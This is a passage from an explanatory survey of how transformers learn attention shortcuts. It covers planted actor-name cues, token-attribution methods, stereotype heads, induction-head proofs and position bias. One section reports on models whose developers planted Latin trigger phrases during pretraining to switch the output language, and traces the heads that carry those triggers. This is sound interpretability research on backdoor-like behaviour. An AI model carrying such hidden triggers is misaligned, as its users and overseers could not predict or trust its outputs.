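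Once a late head is found to matter, the same method can test which earlier components affect its queries, keys or values. Wang, Variengien and colleagues describe this version with four runs. In the third run, they record what the late head would have received if only an earlier head had changed. In the fourth, they give the late head that input and let everything after it respond normally. When the target is the final output, nothing comes after it, so three runs are enough.

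### From the name to the label

The trace begins in the early MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. At the position of the actor's name, they add information to the vector. A few attention heads near the end of the model then attend to the name and use this information to push the prediction towards the associated label. The most important is head 11.2, in the last layer (layers are numbered from 0).

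Head 11.2 meets all four conditions for an attention shortcut. It selects the name, the name predicts the label in training, the name doesn't determine whether a review is favourable, and patching shows that the head affects the prediction.

When the researchers patched the whole circuit at once, they restored 57% of the cue's effect in one class and 69% in the other. The rest must have come through paths outside the circuit.

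Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making "premature decisions", because they push towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. A head can respond to a name as soon as it appears because each position in GPT-2 can draw on the positions before it. "Decisions" is a little strong, since later words can still outweigh the push, and the 33-point drop suggests that they often did.

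The shortcut probably builds on what these heads already did before training on the reviews. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had studied how the original GPT-2 small, without that training, completes a sentence about two people with the right person's name. Heads 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6, all of which the actor shortcut uses, were among those that attended to names in that task. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 mostly attended to the correct name and promoted it, while head 11.2 favoured the other name. Training on the reviews may therefore have needed only to attach a sentiment to the two actors' names and connect existing name-reading heads to the labels. Similarly, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that the effects of four kinds of misleading prompt cue in larger models depend largely on the same few heads, which were already present before post-training.

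### Scoring words through the selected heads

Once the researchers knew which heads carried the shortcut, they used those heads to look for the words responsible. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), splits a head's effect on the logit difference into one part per token. This is possible because the head sums the weighted values of the tokens, and every step from there to the label scores is linear if one ignores the rescaling before the final layer.

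Write *A*<sub>h</sub>(*j*) for the attention weight that head *h* gives to token *j*, and *D*<sub>h</sub>(*j*) for the logit difference that the token's value would produce at full weight. The token's score is then

HTA(*j*) = Σ<sub>h</sub> *A*<sub>h</sub>(*j*) × *D*<sub>h</sub>(*j*),

where the sum runs over the selected heads.

The last column of the table gives these scores for the toy head on the input "Marlowe was dull". HTA would also distinguish the two versions of that head, which an attention map can't do.

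HTA measures only the direct effect of the selected heads. This suits head 11.2, because no attention layer comes after it. It would suit an early head much less, because later layers could transform or cancel its output. HTA also assigns the score to a position rather than strictly to a word. By the later layers, the vector at an actor's surname can contain information from the words before it, including the first name.

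### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established ways of scoring words, neither of which requires any knowledge of the model's heads.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which hides random subsets of the words in a text and records the model's prediction each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which words are present. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model, which only has to be accurate for variations on this one text.

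*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. This can mislead when a model is already confident, because small changes to even the most important word then barely affect the output. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It adds up the gradients along the way, and the resulting scores sum to the total change in the output.

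The comparison used two measures, AUROC and Cohen's *d*. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen shortcut above a randomly chosen non-shortcut, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by their typical spread. A method that always scores the planted name slightly above the non-shortcuts can have a perfect AUROC, but a larger *d* makes it easier to set a threshold that will work on new texts. Eshuijs and colleagues concluded that HTA effectively detects the planted shortcuts.

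HTA also takes little computation once the heads are known, because one run of the model supplies all the attention weights and values. Integrated Gradients needs a gradient at each step along its path, often a hundred or more, and LIME may need a thousand altered copies of each text. But HTA starts with information about where the shortcut is that the other two lack, because the researchers chose its heads by patching this same kind of cue. Finding those heads also takes many runs, which should be included in the comparison if the heads will be used only a few times.

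### Are planted cues a fair test?

A word-scoring method can highlight a word that looks suspicious to a person but that the model ignores. On an ordinary dataset, nobody can be sure when this has happened. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed planting shortcuts in the data, so that the words a method should highlight are known in advance, and described two checks that the model really uses the shortcuts.

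They took a dataset and added 20% more examples, each containing special tokens that determined the label. They then trained one model on the mixture and another on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the special tokens, with labels again set by those tokens. A score near 100% would show that the first model had learned the shortcut, and a chance-level score from the second would show that nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, models trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7%, and models trained on the original data scored 50%. Adding the examples lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

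These checks make the test fair, in that a good method has to find the special tokens. Actor names serve the same purpose in ActorCorr, and the drop in accuracy when a name contradicts the review corresponds to the first check. This check is less complete because the text of the review still matters.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token indicates the label. In the second, the token indicates the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. The table shows the results for film reviews from IMDB. Each number is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked first, for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two, for the others. The LSTM is a recurrent network, not a transformer. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient at each word, without any path from a baseline.

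| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All three methods do very well on the single-token shortcut, but their scores differ on the other two. The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM. The scores also depend on the settings. The figures for Integrated Gradients use a masking or unknown-word token as the baseline. With a padding token, its score for BERT on the single-token shortcut falls from 0.99 to 0.28. LIME's score on BERT's ordered pairs rises from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly improves after that.

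This limits what one can conclude from a test on actor names. An actor's name is close to the single-token shortcut, which several methods already handle well. HTA might do worse on an ordered pair. A model could combine the two tokens at the position of the second, and if a late head read the result from there, HTA would credit only the second token. Results for BERT also may not carry over to GPT-2, in which each position can use only the text before it. Newer methods designed specifically for such models include *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which beat strong baselines at identifying the words a model relies on but takes more time and memory.

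### Switching off the shortcut heads

If a few heads carry the shortcut, removing them should make the model rely more on the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this by deactivating the shortcut heads. In this test, misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points before the ablation and by 6 points afterwards.

Removing shortcut heads eliminated 80% of the accuracy drop, even though the circuit accounted for only 57% and 69% of the cue's effect in the patching results. These results are compatible because patching measures a change in the logit difference, while accuracy depends only on which label has the higher logit. Suppose the text of a negative review contributes −1.5 to the logit difference and the good actor's name contributes +2. The total is +0.5, so the model wrongly answers "positive". If an ablation removes 60% of the name's effect, the total becomes −0.7 and the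 model answers correctly, even though the name still contributes +0.8.

Nearly all of the remaining 6 points came from negative reviews that named the good actor. The ablation therefore worked almost completely for the bad actor's name but less well for the good actor's. More of the good actor's influence may bypass the removed heads, or later heads may compensate for their loss. Alternatively, removing the heads may have shifted all the model's predictions slightly towards "positive". Of these explanations, only a general shift would also lower accuracy on negative reviews that name neither actor.

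### Planting a stereotype in a single token

*BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) used a planted association to look for heads that express social stereotypes. The study covered five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small, and stereotypes about nationality, such as that people from a certain country are always late or are bad drivers.

They started by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for an imaginary country. For each stereotype, they had another language model write 500 short paragraphs that expressed it. They then trained on these paragraphs with the model's existing weights frozen, so that only the vectors for the new token could change. This takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

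Next they ranked the heads. They wrote 100 questions per stereotype, such as what people from a given country are considered to be like on the road, and found a biased and an unbiased answer to each. For every head, they calculated how much its output directly raised the score of the biased answer relative to the unbiased one. HTA uses the same quantity but adds it up over several heads to score each token, while BiasGym adds it up over all the tokens to score each head.

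Finally, they set the highest-ranked heads to zero and asked the model to write about real countries. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated how strongly each text expressed the stereotype, from 0 to 3. People who compared pairs of texts with different ratings agreed with those ratings 88% of the time.

The full method lowered the average rating across the five models from 1.18 to 0.51. However, it included a prompt instruction to avoid stereotypes, and that instruction alone lowered the rating to 0.75. The same procedure with the heads ranked without the planted token lowered it to 0.58. The planted token therefore contributed little on average, and nearly all of its contribution came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. In that model, most of the gain came from a single stereotype, about eating spicy food. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the planted token made the result slightly worse.

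A separate test, without the instruction, gives a better idea of what the heads do. The researchers removed equal numbers of heads from the two rankings, choosing only heads that appeared in one ranking but not the other. They also removed the same number of heads at random.

| Model | No heads removed | Random heads | Heads found without the planted token | Heads found with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
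| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Removing the selected heads had more effect than removing random ones in every model, and Islam and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the selected heads cause the bias. But removing random heads produced an average reduction almost half as large, and in Llama-3.1-8B the reduction was more than three-quarters as large. Damaging a model in almost any way may make its writing less specific, and so less stereotyped.

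The researchers also ran the test in reverse on Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded the outputs of the top 30 heads on prompts with the planted token and copied them into the original model. The rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 2.00 for the model with the planted token. The 30 heads reproduced about 73% of the increase, similar to the share the actor circuit accounted for. This is stronger evidence than the ablation because random damage is unlikely to make a model more stereotyped, though a comparison with 30 random heads would have strengthened it further.

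Even so, these heads aren't clearly attention shortcuts. The ranking shows that a head promotes the biased answer, but not that it attends to the country. It might attend to "on the road", for example, and promote words about driving. The planted association also differs from the one in ActorCorr. Islam and colleagues froze the heads, so training could only find a vector for the new token that made the existing heads produce the stereotype. This can show which heads can express a stereotype once something triggers it, but not how training on biased text would have changed them.

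The method also lowered the average rating in a test based on 66 sentences, which covered 45 stereotypes that the researchers hadn't planted. They conclude that a localised "bias circuit" handles stereotypes in general. But for two of the five models, they removed up to 180 heads in this test, which is too many to call the circuit localised. Removing 30 heads also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by between 0 and 5 points, depending on the model. Another version of BiasGym, which leaves all the heads in place and adds a corrective vector to the model's activations, reduced the stereotypes about as well and didn't affect MMLU scores.

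### Larger models and harder searches

The actor study covers one small model and one kind of cue, so its neat circuit could be a special case. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that parts of the circuit are more general. It examines three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted three-word Latin trigger phrases during pretraining. Each phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German.

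Lasnier and colleagues patched one head at a time, comparing real triggers with fake ones of the same length. They also looked for the heads that carry the output language when a text is already in French or German. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists, where chance would give almost none. Information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers, much as the early MLP layers in GPT-2 enriched the actor's name before later heads read it. Ablating the shared heads clearly disrupted German in the 8-billion-parameter model but had no significant effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models, which trained on a lot of it.

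Other shortcuts may be less concentrated. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, planted cues such as a faint digit in the corner of a picture and trained different blocks of layers on data with and without the cue. No single block accounted for all the loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly learned to encode the cue, and later ones mostly lost information about the real subject of the picture. This study measured which layers' training reduces accuracy, while the actor study looked at which heads carry a cue in a finished model, so the two results are compatible. But the layer results mean that removing a few late heads may leave a model without the information it needs to do the task properly. The model in the actor study evidently still had that information, since accuracy recovered.

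Planted cues can also be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces strong enough to show up even on unrelated text. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set. ActorCorr does well by this standard, because at least 99% of its reviews contain no planted name. BiasGym does worse, because all 500 of its training paragraphs express the same stereotype.

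A harder problem is that Eshuijs and colleagues already knew the cue. Path patching needs a pair of texts that differ only in the cue, so someone has to guess the cue before writing them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation method on models with planted cues and found them ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance. Methods that score parts of the input also sometimes pointed to a cue the model didn't use. HTA reduces the need to know the cue in advance only if heads found with one cue also respond to others. That is plausible for names, since the same heads processed names before any training on reviews, but there is less reason to expect it for a cue like a review's length.

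Researchers can sometimes use a model's errors to decide where to look for a bias that nobody planted. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traced wrong completions of sentences containing "not" to such a bias in attention modules.

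## Proofs about which attention pattern training selects

The experiment with planted actor names shows that training can produce a shortcut, but it doesn't explain why training strengthened the heads that attend to names when the model could have gotten the answer from the rest of the review. For very small models, researchers can work out the reason from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights.

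In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task that a model can solve perfectly in two ways, one of which is a positional shortcut. They proved that the mix of training sequences determines which solution the model learns, because it affects how much each one strengthens during training.

### The copying task

Every sequence in the task contains a special trigger token twice. The token after the first trigger is the output, and the model has to predict it after the second trigger. Random filler tokens come before the first trigger and between the output and the second trigger.

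In the training data, the two stretches of filler always have the same length, *n*. This puts the output at position *n* + 2 and the second trigger at position 2*n* + 3. A head at the second trigger can find the output in two ways. An induction head attends to the token that follows the earlier trigger. A positional shortcut attends to position *n* + 2 whenever the second trigger is at position 2*n* + 3, whatever the tokens are. Both methods are right on every training sequence.

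The table shows a training sequence with filler length 3 and a test sequence with filler lengths 1 and 5. The trigger is "#" and the output is "m".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | c | k | f | # | m | d | p | h | # |
| Test | c | # | m | k | f | d | p | h | # |

The second trigger is at position 9 in both sequences, but the output has moved from position 5 to position 3. The shortcut still attends to position 5 and predicts "f", while the induction head predicts "m".

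### How one gradient step creates both patterns

The model in the proof has a single attention layer with one head. It represents each token by three one-hot vectors, which encode the token's position, its identity, and the identity of the previous token. The third vector supplies the information that an induction head normally gets from an earlier head.

A single query-key matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices. Each entry links a feature of the attending position, such as being at position 9, to a feature of the positions it might attend to, such as coming right after the trigger. A larger entry means a higher attention score.

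All weights start at zero. Kawata and colleagues take one large gradient step on the value matrix, then one on the query-key matrix. With a single trigger and filler length 3, this works as follows:

1. At first every attention score is zero, so the second trigger attends equally to all nine positions. The right answer is always somewhere among them, while any other given filler token usually isn't. The first step therefore makes each such token raise its own score as the next token. It does so both at the token's own position and at the position after it, which records it as the preceding token.
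2. The output is at position 5, and position 6 records it as the preceding token. More attention to either would now raise the score of the right answer, so the second step increases the attention that position 9 gives to both.
3. The second step works through features that recur from sequence to sequence. The attending token is always at position 9 and is always the trigger. Its targets are always at positions 5 and 6, and the one at position 5 always comes right after a trigger. The filler and the output keep changing, so their effects largely average out.

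The matrix now links position 9 to positions 5 and 6 (the positional shortcut) and the trigger to whatever comes right after a trigger (the induction head). Two mixed links also form, from position 9 to whatever comes right after a trigger and from the trigger to positions 5 and 6. All four links are equally strong, so the model has learned a mixture of the two methods.

Now suppose that half the training sequences have filler length 3 and half have length 4. With length 4, the second trigger is at position 11 and the output at position 6. The shortcut needs a separate positional link for each length, and each link is weaker because only half the data strengthens it. The induction head's link, from the trigger to whatever follows a trigger, is the same for both lengths, so all the data strengthens it.

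### The max-sum ratio

Longer sequences strengthen the links less. When attention starts out equal, each of the 2*n* + 3 positions gets a share of 1/(2*n* + 3), and the size of the update is proportional to that share. For long filler, this is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. If *q*<sub>n</sub> is the proportion of training sequences with filler length *n*, the strongest positional link has a strength of about max(*q*<sub>n</sub>/*n*), and the induction link has a strength of about Σ(*q*<sub>n</sub>/*n*). Kawata and colleagues call the first divided by the second the max-sum ratio:

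*R* = max(*q*<sub>n</sub>/*n*) / Σ(*q*<sub>n</sub>/*n*)

If every sequence has filler length 3, the ratio is 1. With equal numbers of sequences of lengths 3 to 8, it is 1/3 divided by the sum of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, or about 0.27. (Using 1/(2*n* + 3) instead of 1/*n* would give 0.24.) With lengths 10 to 15, it is about 0.20. Both mixes contain six lengths, but 1/10 and 1/15 are closer to each other than 1/3 and 1/8 are, so the largest term is a smaller share of the sum.

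The main theorem gives two thresholds for this ratio. If the ratio is below the lower one, the trained model is correct on every test sequence up to its maximum length, including those with unequal filler. If the ratio is above the upper one, the model fails on at least some test sequences. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers in the data, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so a ratio of 0.27 alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will learn the right method. The theorem also doesn't give the failure rate above the upper threshold.

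More triggers make the shortcut more likely because each trigger needs its own induction link. With four triggers, only a quarter of the sequences strengthen each induction link, while sequences with any trigger strengthen the positional links. The table shows the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction link for one trigger. This equals the max-sum ratio multiplied by the number of triggers.

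| Filler lengths | 1 trigger | 2 triggers | 4 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

This effect may be weaker in real language models, where an induction head works for almost any token. The model in the proof represents each token as a one-hot vector, so what it learns about one trigger does not help it with another. Ordinary token vectors overlap, which would let a head learn a more general rule for matching tokens.

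### Lowering the ratio cheaply

Adding more lengths lowers the ratio, but very slowly if the mix still includes the shortest ones. An even mix starting at length 1 needs every length up to 12,367 to reach a ratio of 0.1, while one starting at length 10 needs only the lengths up to 26.

Longer sequences take more computation, however, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the mix that needs the least computation while keeping the ratio at or below one divided by the number of triggers. That mix uses as many filler lengths as there are triggers, starting from 1, and the proportion of sequences with each length is proportional to that length. For four triggers, 10% of the sequences would have filler length 1, 20% length 2, 30% length 3 and 40% length 4. Dividing each proportion by its length gives the same number, so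 no positional link is stronger than the others.

Using this calculation as a recipe requires some caution, because it treats the threshold as exactly one divided by the number of triggers and doesn't account for how many sequences the model needs to see. The proof of the threshold theorem also assumes that the filler has length at least 4, so the proportions are more informative than the specific lengths.

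### Testing the prediction

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model with two triggers and examined its query-key matrix. After training only on filler length 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the induction links. After training on lengths 3 to 8, the induction links were the strongest. The theorem requires filler longer than 3, so it does not cover the length-3 case, but the result there matched the calculation's prediction.

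They then trained models on many ranges of filler length between 3 and 15 and tested them on sequences with unequal filler. Accuracy tended to rise as the range widened, and models with more triggers needed a wider range. In some errors, the model copied the token at the position where the output would have been if the filler lengths had been equal, as one would expect from the shortcut. In others, it copied from the earliest position at which the output appeared in training, regardless of where the second trigger was. The mixed link from the trigger to fixed positions could explain this second kind of error, since it doesn't depend on the second trigger's position.

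A further experiment dropped most of the simplifications. The model had three layers, MLPs, and separate query and key matrices, and its input no longer included the preceding token's identity. All the weights were trained together over many steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser. With more varied lengths, accuracy on unequal filler again improved and shortcut errors became rarer, but the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

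This makes it less likely that the result depends on the single-layer model. Some doubt remains because the three-layer model had only one trigger and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The test sequences were also no longer than the training sequences, whereas the theorem covers any length up to the model's maximum.

The way a model represents position could also affect which attention pattern training selects. The proof gives each position its own label, while many current language models encode the distance between tokens. With a single filler length, the output is always *n* + 1 positions before the second trigger, so a head that attends a fixed distance back would also score 100%. Kawata and colleagues leave the analysis of such encodings to future work.

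The single gradient step is the assumption furthest from ordinary training. One step shows which links training strengthens first, but later steps could change their relative strength. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) says it is unclear whether learning attention in one step is a suitable simplification even for shallow transformers.

More varied data is not always better. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), restricting the training data to cases within the model's capacity made the models learn the exact algorithm for working out which points in a network are connected. In the copying task, variety helps because it weakens the positional links without weakening the induction head. Data varied in another way, such as with a larger choice of filler tokens, would leave the positional links intact.

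### When causes crowd out spurious cues

Training can also discard a spurious cue without any change to the data. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer and data from a minimal causal chain, in which some features cause the answer and others are effects of it. For example, a model might use a patient's exposure to a germ (a cause) and prescription for antibiotics (an effect) to predict whether the patient has an infection. The prescription may predict the infection well in one hospital and badly in another where doctors prescribe differently.

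Zhang and colleagues call the phenomenon correlation crowding-out and describe two linked processes. In the first, "occupation", weights aligned with the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while the others stay small. In the second, "crowding-out", attention scores shift from the effects towards the causes. The trained model then relies almost exclusively on the causes.

This happens only under what Zhang and colleagues call the dominant-coordinate condition. Loosely, this condition requires the causal features to be so strongly correlated that one causal direction dominates the others. They prove that training then converges to such a model and that the model generalises. They also report the same process in experiments on vision and language tasks.

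This result is consistent with the copying task, in which training on a single filler length strengthens a shortcut, because both proofs depend on which signal training strengthens most. When filler lengths vary little, the positional signal is concentrated in a few links and can match or exceed the induction signal. Under the dominant-coordinate condition, the concentrated signal comes from the causes, but neither proof shows that training favors features because they are correct.

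A third proof supports this reading, although it concerns a network without attention. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. The data also contains a spurious feature that predicts the answer by itself. During training, this simpler feature competes with the correct rule and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always becomes dominant.

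The results with actor names suggest that crowding-out is unreliable in practice. Each planted name was an effect of the review's label, like the prescription in the hospital example. GPT-2 still learned to use the names, even though film reviews usually contain many words that express an opinion. Either the reviews didn't meet the dominant-coordinate condition, or the result for the simplified model doesn't apply to a pretrained one.

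### Shallow solutions to automata

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in the computational sense of the light-switch example. An automaton here has a finite set of states and updates its state with each input symbol. A transformer could track the state with one layer per symbol, so a sequence of 100 symbols would take 100 layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. They proved how few layers are enough for different kinds of automaton.

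| Automaton | Layers needed for a sequence of length *T* |
|---|---|
| Any automaton | At most proportional to log *T* |
| "Solvable" automaton | A number that depends on the automaton but not on *T* |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2 |
| "Non-solvable" automaton | More than any fixed number, unless two classes of circuits (TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>) are the same |

The first result comes from treating each symbol as a rule that maps any state to the next. One layer combines neighbouring rules in pairs, the next combines those pairs, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, because seven doublings reach 128.

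The Krohn–Rhodes theorem from algebra breaks a solvable automaton down into two kinds of simple parts: counters that return to zero after reaching a limit, and memory cells that new inputs can overwrite. A single layer can simulate either kind, and the number of stages needed to connect them doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. This method doesn't work for non-solvable automata, such as one that tracks every possible reordering of five objects. The lower bound in the last row also assumes limits on the model's width and numerical precision.

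All these theorems concern what a transformer can represent, not what it will learn. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 models got over 99% of its predictions right on new sequences of the same kind. But training was unstable, and accuracy dropped on longer sequences or when some symbols were more or less frequent than in training.

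For the light switch, the model probably relies on the total number of presses. It does badly on totals that were rare in training, because the later part of the network was trained on few examples of them. Liu and colleagues note that a computational shortcut can thus become a shortcut in the usual sense.

But this failure comes from the later MLP, not the attention pattern. A head that attends evenly to all the entries collects the information the task requires, but the MLP then misuses the total. In the copying task, by contrast, the head attends to the wrong token. An out-of-distribution test can't distinguish these two kinds of failure, so a model that fails the test doesn't necessarily have an attention shortcut.

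### Position preferences from the architecture

A transformer can also favour certain positions when its training data doesn't reward this. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace one such preference to the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and every position attends equally to all the positions available to it. After one layer, the last position contains equal amounts of information from all three tokens. In the second layer, it attends to the second position, which now contains information from the first token too. The first position can attend only to itself. The table shows how much of the information at the last position comes from each token if the model consists only of attention layers.

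| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position, regardless of the text. Restricting each position to attend only to the most recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it. If every position can attend to a fixed group of opening tokens, that group's combined share approaches 1 instead.

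Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. One common kind lowers each attention score by a fixed amount, *m*, for every token of distance, so attention within a single layer falls steadily with distance. But distant tokens can also influence a position through many indirect routes across layers, and the formula for the combined influence of these routes peaks about *t*/(*e*<sup>m</sup> − 1) tokens back after *t* layers. With *m* = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20; with *m* = 0.5, it is about 15 after 10 layers. Rotary encoding, common in current models, has a similar but weaker effect in the same analysis.

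The proof assumes one head per layer, limits on the size of the weights, and no MLPs. It also leaves out the residual stream, which carries each position's own information forward. This omission matters a lot, because real models don't draw nearly all their information from the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include the residual stream by having each layer take a share λ of its information from attention and the rest from the residual stream. They prove that the model draws nearly all its information from the first token only if the λ values of all the layers add up to infinity. A constant λ, however small, leads to this outcome with enough layers.

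With a realistic number of layers, the causal mask gives early tokens more influence, while the residual stream and many position encodings give more to recent ones. Together, they often leave the middle of a text with the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this prediction with the measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The average error was 0.62 of the text's length when the prediction left out the residual stream and 0.09 when it was included, or about 158 and 23 positions in a text of 256 tokens.

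This close agreement shows that a simple account of how information moves can reproduce the preferences of trained models. We can't conclude from it that untrained models have the same preferences, or that training has little to do with them, because the prediction uses values of λ measured in trained models. For the five models with rotary encoding, it also uses their attention averaged over real text.

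Wu and colleagues separated the effect of the architecture from that of the data in an experiment with small attention-only models. Each model was given eight labelled items and had to output the label of the item that matched a query. In one version, the match was equally likely at any of the eight positions, but deeper models still favoured the beginning. This preference comes from the architecture and isn't a shortcut under the four conditions, because position didn't predict the answer in training.

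In another version, the match was always the first or last item, so position did help to find it. Models with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first item, while models with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst on items in the middle. The same training data therefore produced different positional shortcuts, depending on which positions the architecture made it easy to favour.

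## Small transformers trained from scratch

Most proofs about which attention pattern training produces cover only the first steps of training or heavily simplified models. Researchers who train small transformers from scratch can follow the whole process on data they designed and repeat it with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. These experiments help explain why models often use a poor method for a long time before finding a good one, and they test whether the same data always lead to the same method.

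### Attention during a loss plateau

A model's loss, which measures its prediction error, often stays almost flat for a long stretch of training and then drops suddenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies such plateaus mainly with a task called moving-window sum. The model receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and must produce 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number. Each later output is the sum of the number in the same position and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For inputs that begin 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6.

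The model had one layer with one attention head. It used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, so attention weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. The researchers chose it because softmax can itself slow down training, and they wanted to rule that out as the cause of the plateaus. They saw similar plateaus in models with softmax.

Each output depends on only one or two inputs, so the right attention pattern is clear. This let Gopalani and Hu measure how much of the attention goes to the right places:

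progress = Σ<sub>right pairs</sub> |*A*<sub>ij</sub>| / Σ<sub>all pairs</sub> |*A*<sub>ij</sub>|,

where *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. This measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, and it rose more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely changed, but attention progress increased noticeably.

On the plateau, the model got the first output right and did poorly on the rest. Copying the first number isn't an attention shortcut, because the task defines the first output as that number. The researchers call the model's behavior on the plateau a partial solution, and they found others. Models learning to add numbers of up to four digits, for example, first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1.

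To test whether attention was slowing the model's learning, the researchers multiplied its attention to the right positions by a constant throughout training. The model learned the task sooner with a constant of 10 and took much longer with 0.2 or 0.5. They also took the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a fully trained model, froze them, and retrained everything else from random weights. The new model learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Freezing the trained MLP or only the embeddings didn't help. These results are strong evidence that learning where to attend is the slow part of the task.

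Gopalani and Hu leave open why the model is slow to learn the attention pattern. Part of the reason may be that a half-right pattern barely helps. A head that attends to only one of the two numbers lets the model rule out just one of the 17 possible sums.

### Repetition bias

The model also repeated itself early in training. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The vectors at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95. When the researchers multiplied attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start, the cosine peaked at only about 0.6.

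Repetition in the training data affects the form of the model's repetition but can't be its main cause. Gopalani and Hu tested this with a task in which each output is the running total of the inputs, again modulo a fixed number. They chose inputs that never leave the total unchanged, so neighbouring outputs in the training data always differ. Runs of the same token then did not increase significantly, but early in training the model still used the same few tokens over and over.

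A more likely cause is that repetitive output is easy to learn. When the task was to repeat the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau. A head that hasn't yet learned where to attend may also give every output position nearly the same mixture of inputs. This would fit the finding that the vectors became parallel after the attention layer, not before.

The same thing happens early in the training of real language models. In the open Pythia models, the average cosine rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many outputs were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, the cosine fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600, so the repetition bias was brief. It isn't an attention shortcut, since nobody has identified a cue behind it that predicts the answer.

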